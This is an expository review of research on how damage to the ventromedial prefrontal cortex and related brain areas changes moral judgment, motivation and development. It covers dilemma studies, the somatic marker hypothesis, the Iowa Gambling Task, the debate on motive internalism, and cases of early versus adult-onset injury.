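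The patients took some account of the person's beliefs, since they rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts and deliberate harm as worse than accidental harm. Young and colleagues suggest that the patients understood the intention behind a failed attempt but didn't react to it emotionally, and so relied on the harmless outcome. Earlier studies had found that vmPFC patients respond fairly normally to actual events, such as losing money, but weakly to events they have to imagine or infer. A would-be poisoner's intention has to be inferred. However, Young and colleagues did not measure emotion during the task, so their explanation depends on those earlier studies.

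The results also make it harder to call the patients utilitarian in general. A utilitarian has reason to condemn attempted murder, because people who try to kill are dangerous and tolerating them would encourage others. The patients' leniency looks more like a failure to give weight to intentions, which can't be observed directly.

### Damage with the opposite effect

If brain damage merely confused people, damage in different places should not push their answers in opposite directions. Two studies suggest that it does.

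McCormick and colleagues gave the 50 scenarios to five men whose hippocampus had been damaged on both sides by brain inflammation. The men had poor memories but normal reasoning, and they answered most of the scenarios normally. But on the high-conflict ones, they endorsed harm 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.0 per cent for 11 healthy men.

Afterwards, the healthy men said they had pictured the scenes in detail and weighed their horror at killing against the lives it would save. The patients said they had mostly gone by gut feeling and had not pictured the high-conflict scenes. McCormick and colleagues infer that the patients could not imagine the future benefits vividly enough to override their aversion. The patients had stronger skin responses than healthy people, which fits this account. But their responses were stronger for every type of scenario, including those without moral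 content, so the patients may have been more aroused by the whole test.

The comparison with vmPFC patients is weaker than it appears. McCormick and colleagues' healthy men endorsed harm almost as often as the vmPFC patients in Koenigs and colleagues' 2007 study (65.0 and 70.5 per cent). McCormick and colleagues' hippocampal patients endorsed it 33.8 per cent of the time, close to the roughly 34 per cent that the odds ratio implies for healthy people in the 2007 study. Something other than brain damage, perhaps culture, sex or recruitment, evidently shifts the answers by about 30 points. Each study's comparison with its own healthy group is still informative, but no particular rate of endorsement is a sign of damage.

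Other work on the hippocampus has given mixed results. In a 2016 study by Carl Craver and colleagues, patients whose damage included the hippocampus judged normally as a group, though a minority endorsed much more harm than usual. In 2021, Mieke Verfaellie and colleagues found fewer utilitarian judgments in patients who had lost tissue in the hippocampus and in the amygdala on one side, but more in a patient whose amygdala was damaged on both sides. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) review these conflicting results and suspect that the amygdala is part of the explanation, because its subregions do different things.

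Researchers studied five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had hardened the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain but spared the rest of the amygdala. The patients' IQs matched those of 11 healthy people from the same area. In moral dilemmas, the patients said yes to sacrificing a life 61 percentage points less often than the healthy people did. All 11 healthy people would have turned the trolley to save five, but none of the patients would. Ten of the healthy people and none of the patients accepted a deadly vaccine test on one person that would save millions.

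This effect was much larger than in vmPFC patients and did not depend on whether the harm was personal. The patients understood that more people would die if they refused. Four of the five explained that they found the sacrifice too distressing or painful, and the fifth said only that refusing felt best.

These patients' refusal to sacrifice anyone is not part of a general increase in concern for others, even though in earlier experiments they entrusted strangers with twice as much money as healthy people did, without expecting a fair return. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that the generosity of people with this kind of damage falls more sharply as the recipient becomes more socially distant, and that differences in empathy do not explain this.

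### Feeling against calculation

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is the usual explanation of the vmPFC results. According to the theory, the thought of harming someone directly triggers an automatic emotional aversion, while slower reasoning weighs the harms and benefits. In most dilemmas the two responses agree or one is weak, but in high-conflict personal dilemmas both are strong and favor different judgments. If vmPFC damage weakens the aversion, reasoning should determine the judgment more often.

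This explains why the patients answered so many questions normally. Turning a trolley provokes less aversion, so losing that aversion changes the answer less. Leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car seat is repugnant, but a patient who no longer feels the repugnance still knows the rule against it, and breaking the rule would serve no greater good. Some evidence from healthy people also fits this explanation. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* cites a 2021 study by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues in which people who reasoned better gave more utilitarian answers.

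The ultimatum game poses one difficulty for the idea that vmPFC damage leaves reason free of emotion. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who cared only about maximizing their money would accept any offer above zero, yet vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens social emotions such as compassion and guilt, and also makes anger harder to control when someone provokes the patient. In *Response to Greene*, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) also argue that the loss is selective, affecting the motives that lead people to help and spare others. On both accounts, emotion still influences patients' decisions after the damage.

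The anatomy also poses a problem for Greene's account. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) points out that the damage in Koenigs and colleagues' patients included an area at the front of the brain to which Greene had assigned the mental control behind utilitarian choices. Losing that area should have made such choices rarer, but the patients made them more often. Greene and Amitai Shenhav have since proposed that the vmPFC combines emotional and practical considerations into an overall judgment, and Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that it regulates emotion. If the vmPFC combines considerations, the patients may still have the aversion but no longer give it proper weight.

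Van Honk and colleagues distinguish between two ways of assigning value, instead of contrasting feeling with reason. A "model-free" process attaches a value directly to an act, based on past rewards and punishments, so pushing someone seems bad whatever follows. A "model-based" process predicts the act's outcome and assigns a value to that. Both involve emotion, since people must care about an outcome for it to count. On this view, damage to the basolateral amygdala disables the model-based process and leaves only the model-free one. Although the theory comes mainly from experiments on rodents, and the dilemmas did not test the two processes separately, it explains how patients could understand that five people would die and still give that fact almost no weight.

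### What a "utilitarian" answer reveals

Someone could say yes to the footbridge question out of strong concern for the five people on the track or out of weak concern for the person on the bridge. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* calls it puzzling that patients who are losing their empathy appear to follow a theory based on everyone's happiness.

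Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, looked for both explanations in 16 healthy people. Participants gave more utilitarian answers if they scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match), or on "psychoticism", a trait that includes aggression and lack of empathy (0.58). The two traits were almost unrelated, so the same answers seemed to come from two kinds of people. When those high in psychoticism endorsed harm, they showed less activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, an area associated with guilt and concern for others. Lesions to the vmPFC often include this area.

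Sixteen people are too few to be sure, but the patients resemble the second kind. They decide quickly, lack the bodily response before endorsing harm, and show little empathy in daily life. None of the dilemma studies found that they had become more concerned about the five people on the track, so "more willing to harm" describes the result better than "more utilitarian".

Answers to dilemmas may also be poor predictors of conduct, so a patient who says they would shoot the dying sailor is not necessarily dangerous. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, report that people's moral judgments and their actions are only weakly correlated. To act well, a person must also notice that a situation raises a moral question, want to do the right thing and persist in doing it. Van Honk and colleagues state that hypothetical sacrifices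 are consistent with real decisions in healthcare and war, but the two articles they cite, on military medical ethics and on the effect of default options, did not compare the same people's answers and actions.

### One input or the values themselves

The dilemma studies mostly suggest that vmPFC damage in adulthood alters one input to moral judgment, the emotional response to the thought of hurting someone or of someone intending harm. The patients' answers changed only where that response would normally have decided the judgment. If they had stopped valuing other people altogether, some would likely have been willing to leave the injured man by the road, and they would likely have excused successful poisonings as well as failed ones.

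A person can reject an obviously wrong act just by remembering the rule against it, and Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules. Normal answers to easy questions therefore show that the patients still know what is right, but not that they still care about it. Cameron, Reber and colleagues, in *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (2018), found that vmPFC patients made weaker moral judgments both deliberately and spontaneously, which is more than the loss of a quick emotional signal would predict. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients put less effort into earning rewards for someone else.

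Whether the patients lost part of a value or only a feeling that informed their judgments also depends on what it means to value another person. For most people, caring about others includes recoiling from the thought of hurting them, so a patient who no longer recoils has lost part of the value itself. Someone who regards kindness as a principle might say instead that the patients kept the principle and lost a prompt that helped them apply it.

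## Knowing what is right and being moved to do it

A patient who gives sensible answers to moral questions may still feel no need to act on them. Damasio proposed a theory of decision-making to explain how this could happen. Philosophers have since used the same patients to debate whether a person can sincerely believe an act is right without being moved to do it.

### What EVR still knew

EVR managed his life so badly after his operation that he may have seemed to have forgotten how social life works. To check, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him five tests of social and moral reasoning in 1991. *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, by Linquist and Bartol, describes the tests in detail.

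In one test, he thought of significantly more solutions to everyday problems, such as persuading a friend to watch a different television programme, than the comparison group did. In another, he imagined temptations, such as a bank teller handing him too much money, and mentioned more consequences than other people did when explaining what he would take into account. He also scored above normal at planning how to reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. In a fourth test, he predicted from cartoons how a scene would turn out. In the last, an interview about moral dilemmas, he reasoned at the level of a typical adult.

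An earlier examination had included a story in which a psychiatrist refused to treat a castaway who had nightmares after killing his companion for food. EVR said the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve treatment.

EVR had clearly kept his social and moral knowledge, but he may not be typical. In the 2017 study of awkward situations, vmPFC patients thought of fewer valid options than other people, whereas EVR thought of more. Linquist and Bartol know of no attempt to repeat the five tests with other patients. The examiners also gave EVR every problem, so he never had to notice one himself, and he didn't have to act on his answers.

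### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that people normally choose with the help of bodily reactions they have learned from experience. Linquist and Bartol illustrate this with a girl who runs into the road after a ball and gets a stern scolding. The process has three steps:

1. The scolding upsets the girl, and her brain associates this bodily reaction with the road and the ball.
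2. The next time her ball rolls towards a road, the sight brings back some of the same reaction. This revived reaction is a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body.
3. The marker makes running into the road seem bad and draws her attention to the danger. A marker left by a pleasant experience would make an option more attractive.

In Damasio's account, the amygdala is needed for the original reaction and the vmPFC for connecting that reaction to the thought of an option. A marker can work without the person noticing it. The brain can also imitate the bodily state without any change in the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.

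A person without markers could still list the consequences of each option, but no option would feel better or worse than the others. This might explain why EVR could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one. It might also explain why he went into a disastrous business, if the prospect of losing his savings did not alarm him.

In a 1990 experiment, Damasio and colleagues showed patients with vmPFC damage pictures of things like car crashes and nudes. The patients had no skin conductance response when they looked in silence, but when they described the pictures aloud, their responses were as strong as other people's. They could therefore still react emotionally, but seeing something emotional was not enough to trigger a reaction.

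### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, working with Damasio, designed a card game to reproduce the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some cards also carry a penalty.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Total wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
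| Total penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Players don't know this schedule or that the game ends after 100 cards. To do well, they have to give up the decks with the larger wins.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, summarize a 1997 experiment in which they recorded players' skin conductance and regularly stopped the game to ask what they knew. While healthy players still seemed unable to say which decks were bad, they began to prefer the good decks and to show a skin conductance response just before drawing from a bad one. On average, they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th.

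Patients with vmPFC damage responded after wins and losses, but not before a risky choice. They moved away from a bad deck after a penalty, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner and more often. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This failure to act on what they knew is the closest laboratory parallel to EVR's life.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The claim that bodily signals guide people before they know what they are doing has not held up well. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that players in the 1997 study had known more than they said, because Bechara's team had asked them only broad questions about what was going on and how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland repeated the game with 20 students who answered those same questions and 20 who filled in a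 detailed questionnaire.

After 20 cards, most students in the second group could already identify one of the best decks so far. Those who chose well could nearly always give figures for wins and losses that justified the choice. The students' answers were better than their choices, perhaps because some of them were still exploring the decks or taking risks. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence that people chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

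Bechara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about whether players have an emotional signal, not whether they have conscious knowledge. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the hypothesis without its most striking evidence. If healthy players know which decks are good, that knowledge could explain both their choices and their sweating.

Some patients understood the game and still played badly, which Maia and McClelland (2005) attribute to a problem with reversal learning, the ability to change a response when it stops being rewarded. The bad decks look better at the start because their large penalties come later, so every player first learns to prefer them and must then unlearn the preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage. The vmPFC patients then played about as well as healthy people.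 If they had lacked the signals needed to weigh risks, they should have done badly in this version too.

Bechara and colleagues argue that the signal to stop a rewarded habit is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland think this is unlikely, because the vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also impairs reversal learning. The brain therefore seems able to change a habit without a signal through the body, although no experiment has ruled out such a signal.

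Other critics complain that the hypothesis is too vague. Dunn and colleagues (2006) blame this vagueness for much of the controversy, according to Linquist and Bartol, who count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary or only helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and at what stage of a decision they act. Dunn and colleagues also suggest that patients may simply not care enough about losing to avoid it.

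Linquist and Bartol distinguish five stages of making a decision: recognizing that one is needed, thinking of options, considering what matters about each, evaluating them, and carrying out the choice. EVR did well on tests of the middle stages, so they place his problem at the first stage or the last. The original report on him supports the last, since it describes a man who woke up with no apparent impulse to wash, eat or go to work.

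That may be right about EVR, but evaluation is probably also impaired in many vmPFC patients. A failure to notice a decision or carry one out doesn't easily explain their inconsistent choices between foods, colours and faces. Answering a question about a psychiatrist's duty doesn't require a person to rank things they want for themselves.

Poor play in the gambling task is also weak evidence about a person's concern for others. In an adapted version, J.S., who attacked people without regret, mostly avoided the losing packs. C.L.A., who treated people normally, drew almost only from them. A direct test of concern for others has to involve someone else's interests.

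### Working and learning for another person

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues measured how much physical effort people would make for a stranger. They first recorded how hard each participant could squeeze a handle. On each turn, the participant could then rest for one credit or squeeze at 30 to 70 per cent of that strength for two to ten credits. The credits became money for the participant on half the turns, and on the other half for a stranger the participant had briefly met without learning their identity.

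The 25 vmPFC patients chose to work for themselves about as often as the 40 healthy people and the 15 patients with damage elsewhere. But their odds of choosing to work for the stranger were about a third of those for healthy people. They earned 27 per cent less for the stranger than healthy people did, and 24 per cent less than the other patients did.

They also made less effort after choosing to help. When the money was for the stranger, they squeezed hard enough on 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent when it was for themselves. Healthy people succeeded on about 97 per cent of attempts in both cases. Weakness, fatigue or a failure to understand the task cannot easily explain the difference, because the patients could squeeze hard enough when the money was for themselves.

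The effect depended on where in the vmPFC the damage was. Patients with damage on the inner surface, including the subgenual cingulate cortex, were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Patients with damage further to the side helped more than other vmPFC patients, but this does not show that the damage made them more generous than they were before. If the two parts do have different roles, an average over all vmPFC patients can hide large differences between them, and a small study could get a different result just by recruiting a different mix of patients.

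Helping someone often depends on learning what is good for them, and vmPFC patients also have trouble with this kind of learning. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) tested 28 vmPFC patients, 21 patients with other damage and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar symbols, one of which won points 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In some rounds the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing.

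When playing for the stranger, the vmPFC patients chose the better symbol only 57 per cent of the time, too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing. They chose it more often when no one benefited, so they could learn which symbol was better. Neither comparison group did worse for the stranger than for no one.

Gueguen and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the choices. After each outcome, the model changes its estimate of a symbol's value according to

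new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate).

Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a player's current estimate is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, a win raises the estimate to 0.7. With a rate of 0.1, it rises only to 0.55, so the player takes much longer to settle on the better symbol. The patients had lower learning rates after good outcomes for the stranger than after equally good outcomes that benefited no one. Damage to the subgenual cingulate cortex was associated with this pattern, which agrees with the results of the squeezing task. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two studies were independent, but many of the same researchers ran both, and some patients may have taken part in both.

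The vmPFC patients also had a problem in the learning task that did not involve other people. Unlike both comparison groups, they did not choose more accurately for their own money than for worthless points. Their own gains influenced their learning less than normal, even though patients in the squeezing task worked normally for themselves. One possible reason is that the squeezing task displayed the reward and the effort before every choice, whereas people in the learning task had to learn the value of each choice from experience.

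### Willing to empathize, less willing to help

In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) did not find that patients with vmPFC damage avoid thinking about other people's feelings. They had predicted this avoidance, which would be expected if the damage reduces concern for others.

The study included 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 patients with other brain damage and 16 healthy people. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose either to write about what the child was feeling or to describe the child's appearance. In a second task, they chose either to judge another person's emotional reaction to a picture or to report their own.

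| Share of choices in favour of empathy | vmPFC patients | Other patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a refugee child's feelings | 47% | 44% | 37% |
| Judging another person's reaction | 33% | 33% | 31% |

Healthy people rated writing about the children's feelings as clearly more effortful than describing their appearance, but the vmPFC patients' ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly. Scheffer and colleagues had expected the patients to find empathy more demanding.

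These results are compatible with the other two studies if vmPFC damage mainly weakens the influence of other people's interests on action. In the empathy tasks, both options required an answer and a wait of at least ten seconds, and neither helped anyone. In the squeezing task, helping took effort and earned a real person money. A patient could be willing to think about a child's distress and yet be hardly more inclined to do something about it as a result. Scheffer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. Participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but vmPFC patients did not.

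The empathy study may also have missed a real difference. With just 13 patients, it could reliably detect only a fairly large one, and seven of them had damage on only one side. It did not test whether the patients understood the children's feelings correctly, and the refugees were strangers in photographs. Giving the same patients both the empathy and squeezing tasks would help decide between these explanations. If those with damage on the inner surface chose empathy as often as healthy people but still worked less for the stranger, the result would be good evidence that the damage affects the step from thinking about others to helping them.

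### Can a moral belief leave someone unmoved?

Motive internalism is the philosophical view that moral beliefs by their nature motivate, so anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right must be moved to some degree to do it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who thinks they ought not to lie may lie anyway, but on this view they must still have had some motivation to be honest. Its opponents, externalists, think that moral belief and motivation usually go together, but that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it.

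Adina Roskies used vmPFC patients to argue against internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). Her argument has two premises besides the definition of the view:

1. If motive internalism is true, everyone who sincerely judges an act right has at least some motivation to do it.
2. Some vmPFC patients sincerely judge that certain acts are right.
3. These patients have no motivation to do those acts.
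4. Therefore, motive internalism is false.

An internalist could avoid the conclusion by limiting the claim to people whose minds work normally. Roskies replies that internalism then becomes too weak to be interesting. Externalists already agree that moral beliefs normally motivate people, so the dispute is about whether those beliefs necessarily do.

Most replies to Roskies attack the second premise. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggest that the patients may use words such as "right" only to report what other people call right. Michael Cholbi rejects that interpretation but still doubts that the patients have the moral beliefs they express. A person can reason that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that this kind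 of reasoning alone would never lead the patients to conclude that selling people is wrong, because they would also have to accept an unconditional claim, such as that enslaving people is wrong.

Cholbi also argues that the patients are unreliable about their own moral beliefs because they have trouble understanding other people's minds. But Roskies points out that they fail mainly on tests involving emotion, such as recognizing a social blunder, and pass the standard tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief. Knowing one's own belief also doesn't depend on being able to attribute it to others. When Fermat arrived at his last theorem, he knew he believed it, although he would have had no grounds for thinking anyone else did.

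Cholbi's remaining argument is that a belief should show in what a person feels and does, and the patients' supposed moral beliefs do not. This is reasonable as a rule of thumb, since people often say things they don't believe. But treating it as a strict requirement means assuming that no one can hold a moral belief without being moved by it, which is the point in dispute.

Roskies compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories but still know who they are. On her account, the vmPFC is needed to learn moral concepts, but not to keep or use them, and it is also needed to connect moral beliefs to emotion and action. If that connection were broken, patients would keep their moral beliefs, but those beliefs would no longer affect what they do.

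Later experiments make the second premise somewhat less secure. Roskies relied on evidence that the patients answer moral questions as other people do, but in these experiments they judged failed attempts at murder too leniently and accepted more harm in difficult dilemmas. She also wrote that, as far as she knew, they can distinguish moral rules from conventions. But J.S. barely distinguished them, although his damage probably extended to the amygdala. Still, her argument needs only one sincere moral belief that fails to motivate. EVR's explanation of the psychiatrist's duty seems to express a sincere belief, even if vmPFC patients judge more difficult cases differently from other people.

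The third premise is much weaker, and Kennett and Fine deny it. The patients' missing skin responses do not show that they lacked all motivation. The responses returned when the patients described the pictures aloud, and sweating is only an indirect sign of being moved to act. EVR's listlessness also affected washing and eating, so it was not a specifically moral failure, and he did eventually wash and eat.

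The squeezing task is further evidence that vmPFC patients have some motive to help. They earned 27 per cent less for the stranger than healthy people did, but they still earned a good deal. This does not prove that their moral beliefs moved them, because they may have wanted to please the experimenters, and nobody asked whether they thought they ought to help. But internalism requires only that some motivation remain, so a reduced willingness to help is compatible with it.

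A decisive case against internalism would be a patient who sincerely judged a particular act right, was free to do it, and showed no inclination at all to do it. No published vmPFC case comes close to this standard. It would also be hard to meet, because failing to detect a motive does not show that there is none. An internalist could always suggest that the motive was too weak to measure, or that the patient had not made a full moral judgment.

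The patients therefore don't refute the minimal form of internalism. They are better evidence against the stronger idea that understanding what is right guarantees normal motivation to do it. EVR could explain a duty clearly and still fail to meet his own obligations at work. Patients who knew which decks were bad kept drawing from them. Brain damage can weaken a belief's influence on conduct while leaving much of the belief intact, whether or not it can remove that influence completely.

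## Damage in childhood compared with damage in adulthood

EVR had learned what people owe one another long before his operation, so his case can't show what the vmPFC contributes to learning this. An adult who goes deaf can usually still speak, but a child born deaf has great difficulty learning to speak, because hearing matters more for acquiring speech than for keeping it. Similarly, the vmPFC may matter more for acquiring moral values than for keeping them.

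If the vmPFC only helped people act on their values, a child with damage there should still learn the rules and grow up to resemble EVR. If it only helped people learn values, damage in adulthood should not affect conduct, but it often does. If it did both, early damage should leave a person with poorer moral knowledge as well as worse conduct. Most of the few known cases of early damage fit this pattern, but not all do.

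### Four adults injured as small children

*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes two adults with damage to both frontal lobes. One of them, G.K., had bleeding around his brain in the first week of life. As an adult, he entered psychiatric hospitals 27 times in ten years and went to prison eight times, on charges that included assault, forgery and theft. His offences were clumsy. Once, when a hospital attendant restricted him for bad behaviour, he escaped from the locked ward, scratched the attendant's car with broken glass, signed his name and went back inside.

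A car hit the other patient, M.H., when she was four, and she was unconscious for two days. Over the next year she began to have violent outbursts, and her family eventually lived in fear of her. When she had a daughter, she dressed the baby too lightly in bad weather, left her alone for long periods and saw nothing wrong with this.

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two more adults they had examined in Iowa. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She went on to steal, lie constantly and physically abuse people. The other was a 23-year-old man who had lost part of his right frontal lobe in a tumour operation when he was three months old. He managed to finish school, but without its routine he spent his days watching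 television, ran up large debts, stole and sometimes attacked people. Neither expressed remorse.

All four of them answered questions from a test of moral reasoning based on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work. In its best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The score depends on the reasons a person gives, not on whether they approve of the theft. At Kohlberg's stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and personal advantage. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and the social order. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to general principles. Most people have left the first two stages by adolescence.

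| Patient | Age at injury or surgery | Intelligence | Moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.K. | First week | IQ 96 | Stage 3 |
| Man in Iowa | 3 months | Normal | Stage 1 or 2 |
| Woman in Iowa | 15 months | Normal | Stage 1 or 2 |
| M.H. | 4 years | IQ 78 | Stage 1 |
| EVR | 35 years | Verbal IQ 120 | About stage 4 or 5 |

The Iowa patients are the best evidence that early damage can prevent someone from acquiring moral knowledge. Their general knowledge, arithmetic and memory were normal, yet they reasoned about right and wrong like children of about ten. They also thought of few ways to settle everyday disputes and paid little attention to the consequences of breaking rules, whereas EVR had done well on the same kinds of test. In the gambling task, they chose as badly as patients injured as adults. Like those patients, they had no skin response before a risky choice, although their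 response to a sudden loud noise was normal.

G.K. does not fit this account. His injury was the earliest of the four, but he said Heinz should steal the drug because "human life is more important than money". Like EVR, he could give a respectable moral answer, but his own conduct showed little sign of it. After he made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was that her father might kill him.

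M.H. said Heinz should not steal because he would go to jail and "fry in the electric chair". Her low IQ may partly explain such a simple answer. Price and colleagues also asked both patients to work out why some plants were healthy and others were dying, a problem with no moral content. Neither could isolate the cause, which was the plant food. The Iowa patients failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. So early damage affected more than moral learning in all four patients.

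Their conduct was also worse than that of most people injured as adults. Anderson's team had studied more than 25 patients whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood, and reported that these patients generally did not steal or attack people. Violent patients such as J.S. are exceptions.

### Family, schooling and the choice of cases

A difficult home could produce many of the same problems, but the Iowa patients grew up in stable middle-class families with attentive parents, and their siblings behaved normally. Family background is harder to rule out for G.K., whose mother had depression and alcoholism, though four of his five brothers graduated from college.

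*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) also compares a patient with his siblings. B.W. was a 14-year-old boy whose left vmPFC had formed abnormally before birth, so he never had a healthy vmPFC while he was learning values. His intelligence was average or better. He stole, lied, set fires and hit his father on the head with a wrench the day after his father had restrained him. On a parent-rated scale of callousness, he scored 9, while each of the three siblings tested scored 1.

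B.W. also had epilepsy, and his seizures became more frequent as his conduct got worse. When surgeons later removed the malformed tissue, they found abnormal cells in his left amygdala that scans had missed, so it is hard to tell how much of his behaviour came from the vmPFC. The other cases have the same problem. Price and colleagues could not establish exactly how far their patients' damage extended, and the man in Iowa had damage on only one side, much of it outside the vmPFC.

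The siblings' normal behaviour makes bad parenting or a shared family environment a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out every social explanation. A child who hits others loses friends, and with them many chances to learn how to treat people. Teachers may give up on the child, and treatment centres place the child with others in trouble. Some of the missing moral knowledge could therefore be a result of the bad conduct rather than its cause.

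Price and colleagues' patients came to researchers' attention because of their behaviour. Someone who damaged the same area as a baby and grew up to be considerate would have had no reason to visit a psychiatric clinic. Without knowing how many such people there are, nobody can use a few striking cases to calculate the risk that early damage will lead to such behaviour. The case of a child known as GC suggests that outcomes vary. At eight, GC had damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes and poor abstract thinking and mental control, but considerably preserved social and emotional abilities.

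### Self-serving choices

Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues (2014) compared early and late damage more directly, using 50 short scenarios like those in the adult dilemma studies. They compared eight people whose vmPFC was damaged between birth and age 16 with the six adult-onset patients from Koenigs and colleagues' study. Other comparison groups included 12 healthy people and people with early damage elsewhere in the brain.

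In some of the scenarios, a person's own interests conflicted with a moral rule, as in one about harming an annoying boss. In others, breaking a rule would protect someone else, such as telling a lie to save people from physical harm. Others were high-conflict dilemmas, like the one about smothering a baby.

| What the harm or rule-breaking achieves | Injured by age 16 | Injured as adults |
|---|---|---|
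| Benefits oneself | Accepted more often than normal | Normal |
| Protects others without directly harming anyone | Normal | Normal |
| Saves several people by directly harming one | Accepted more often than normal | Accepted more often than normal |

Researchers at the University of Iowa report that patients injured before the age of five accepted self-serving acts most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Like healthy people, those injured as adults rarely accepted them. The researchers think the vmPFC helps children learn from the reactions their selfish acts provoke. A child who grabs a toy sees another child cry and gets scolded by a parent, and after this happens many times, grabbing comes to seem bad. Once someone has learned this, later damage doesn't remove it.

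This is good evidence that judging selfish harm to be wrong depends less on the vmPFC as people get older. It is weaker evidence about exactly when this changes, because dividing eight people by age leaves very small groups. The early-onset patients approved of most rule-breaking that protected people, so the researchers conclude that they valued other people's welfare but gave it too little weight against their own. But a person who sees nothing wrong with lying might also approve of lies that protect people, without caring much about the people protected.

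### Children with milder problems

Children tend to look less severely affected when doctors identify them by their injury rather than their conduct. For *Moral Reasoning in Children with Focal Brain Insults to Frontotemporal Regions*, Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues (2017) recruited 15 patients aged 8 to 16 from a hospital's neurosurgery department, all with a focal lesion in a frontal or temporal lobe. They matched each patient with a healthy child of the same sex and similar age and parental education.

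The children looked at pictures of ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to cheat at a game, then chose what to do and explained why.

| | Patients | Healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable choices (of 10) | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Maturity of reasons (of 50) | 23.5 | 28.3 |
| Empathy (of 22) | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| IQ | 99.7 | 108.3 |

The patients scored significantly lower than the healthy children for their choices, reasons and empathy, but the differences were modest and both groups mostly made acceptable choices. The patients' parents reported more emotional and behavioural problems overall, though the average score was below the level of clinical concern. Rule-breaking did not differ significantly between the groups. One 16-year-old with a frontal tumour gave more mature reasons than most of the healthy children.

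The IQ gap of nearly nine points was not statistically significant, but it was too large to dismiss in such a small study, so the results don't establish that moral reasoning suffered while intelligence was spared. Few of the lesions were in the vmPFC, and Chiasson and colleagues had too few patients to test whether lesion site mattered. Older patients reasoned more maturely than younger ones, as is also true of healthy children. This looks more like a delay in development than a halt, although confirming that would require testing the same children repeatedly.

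### Age, location and the choice of test

Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, reviewed 27 studies and concluded that earlier injuries lead to greater moral impairment. The pattern is less regular than their summary suggests. They place both of Price and colleagues' patients at the lowest level of moral reasoning, but G.K. gave a stage 3 answer, which is above that level. G.K. was injured at birth, yet reasoned more maturely than the other patient, who was injured at four.

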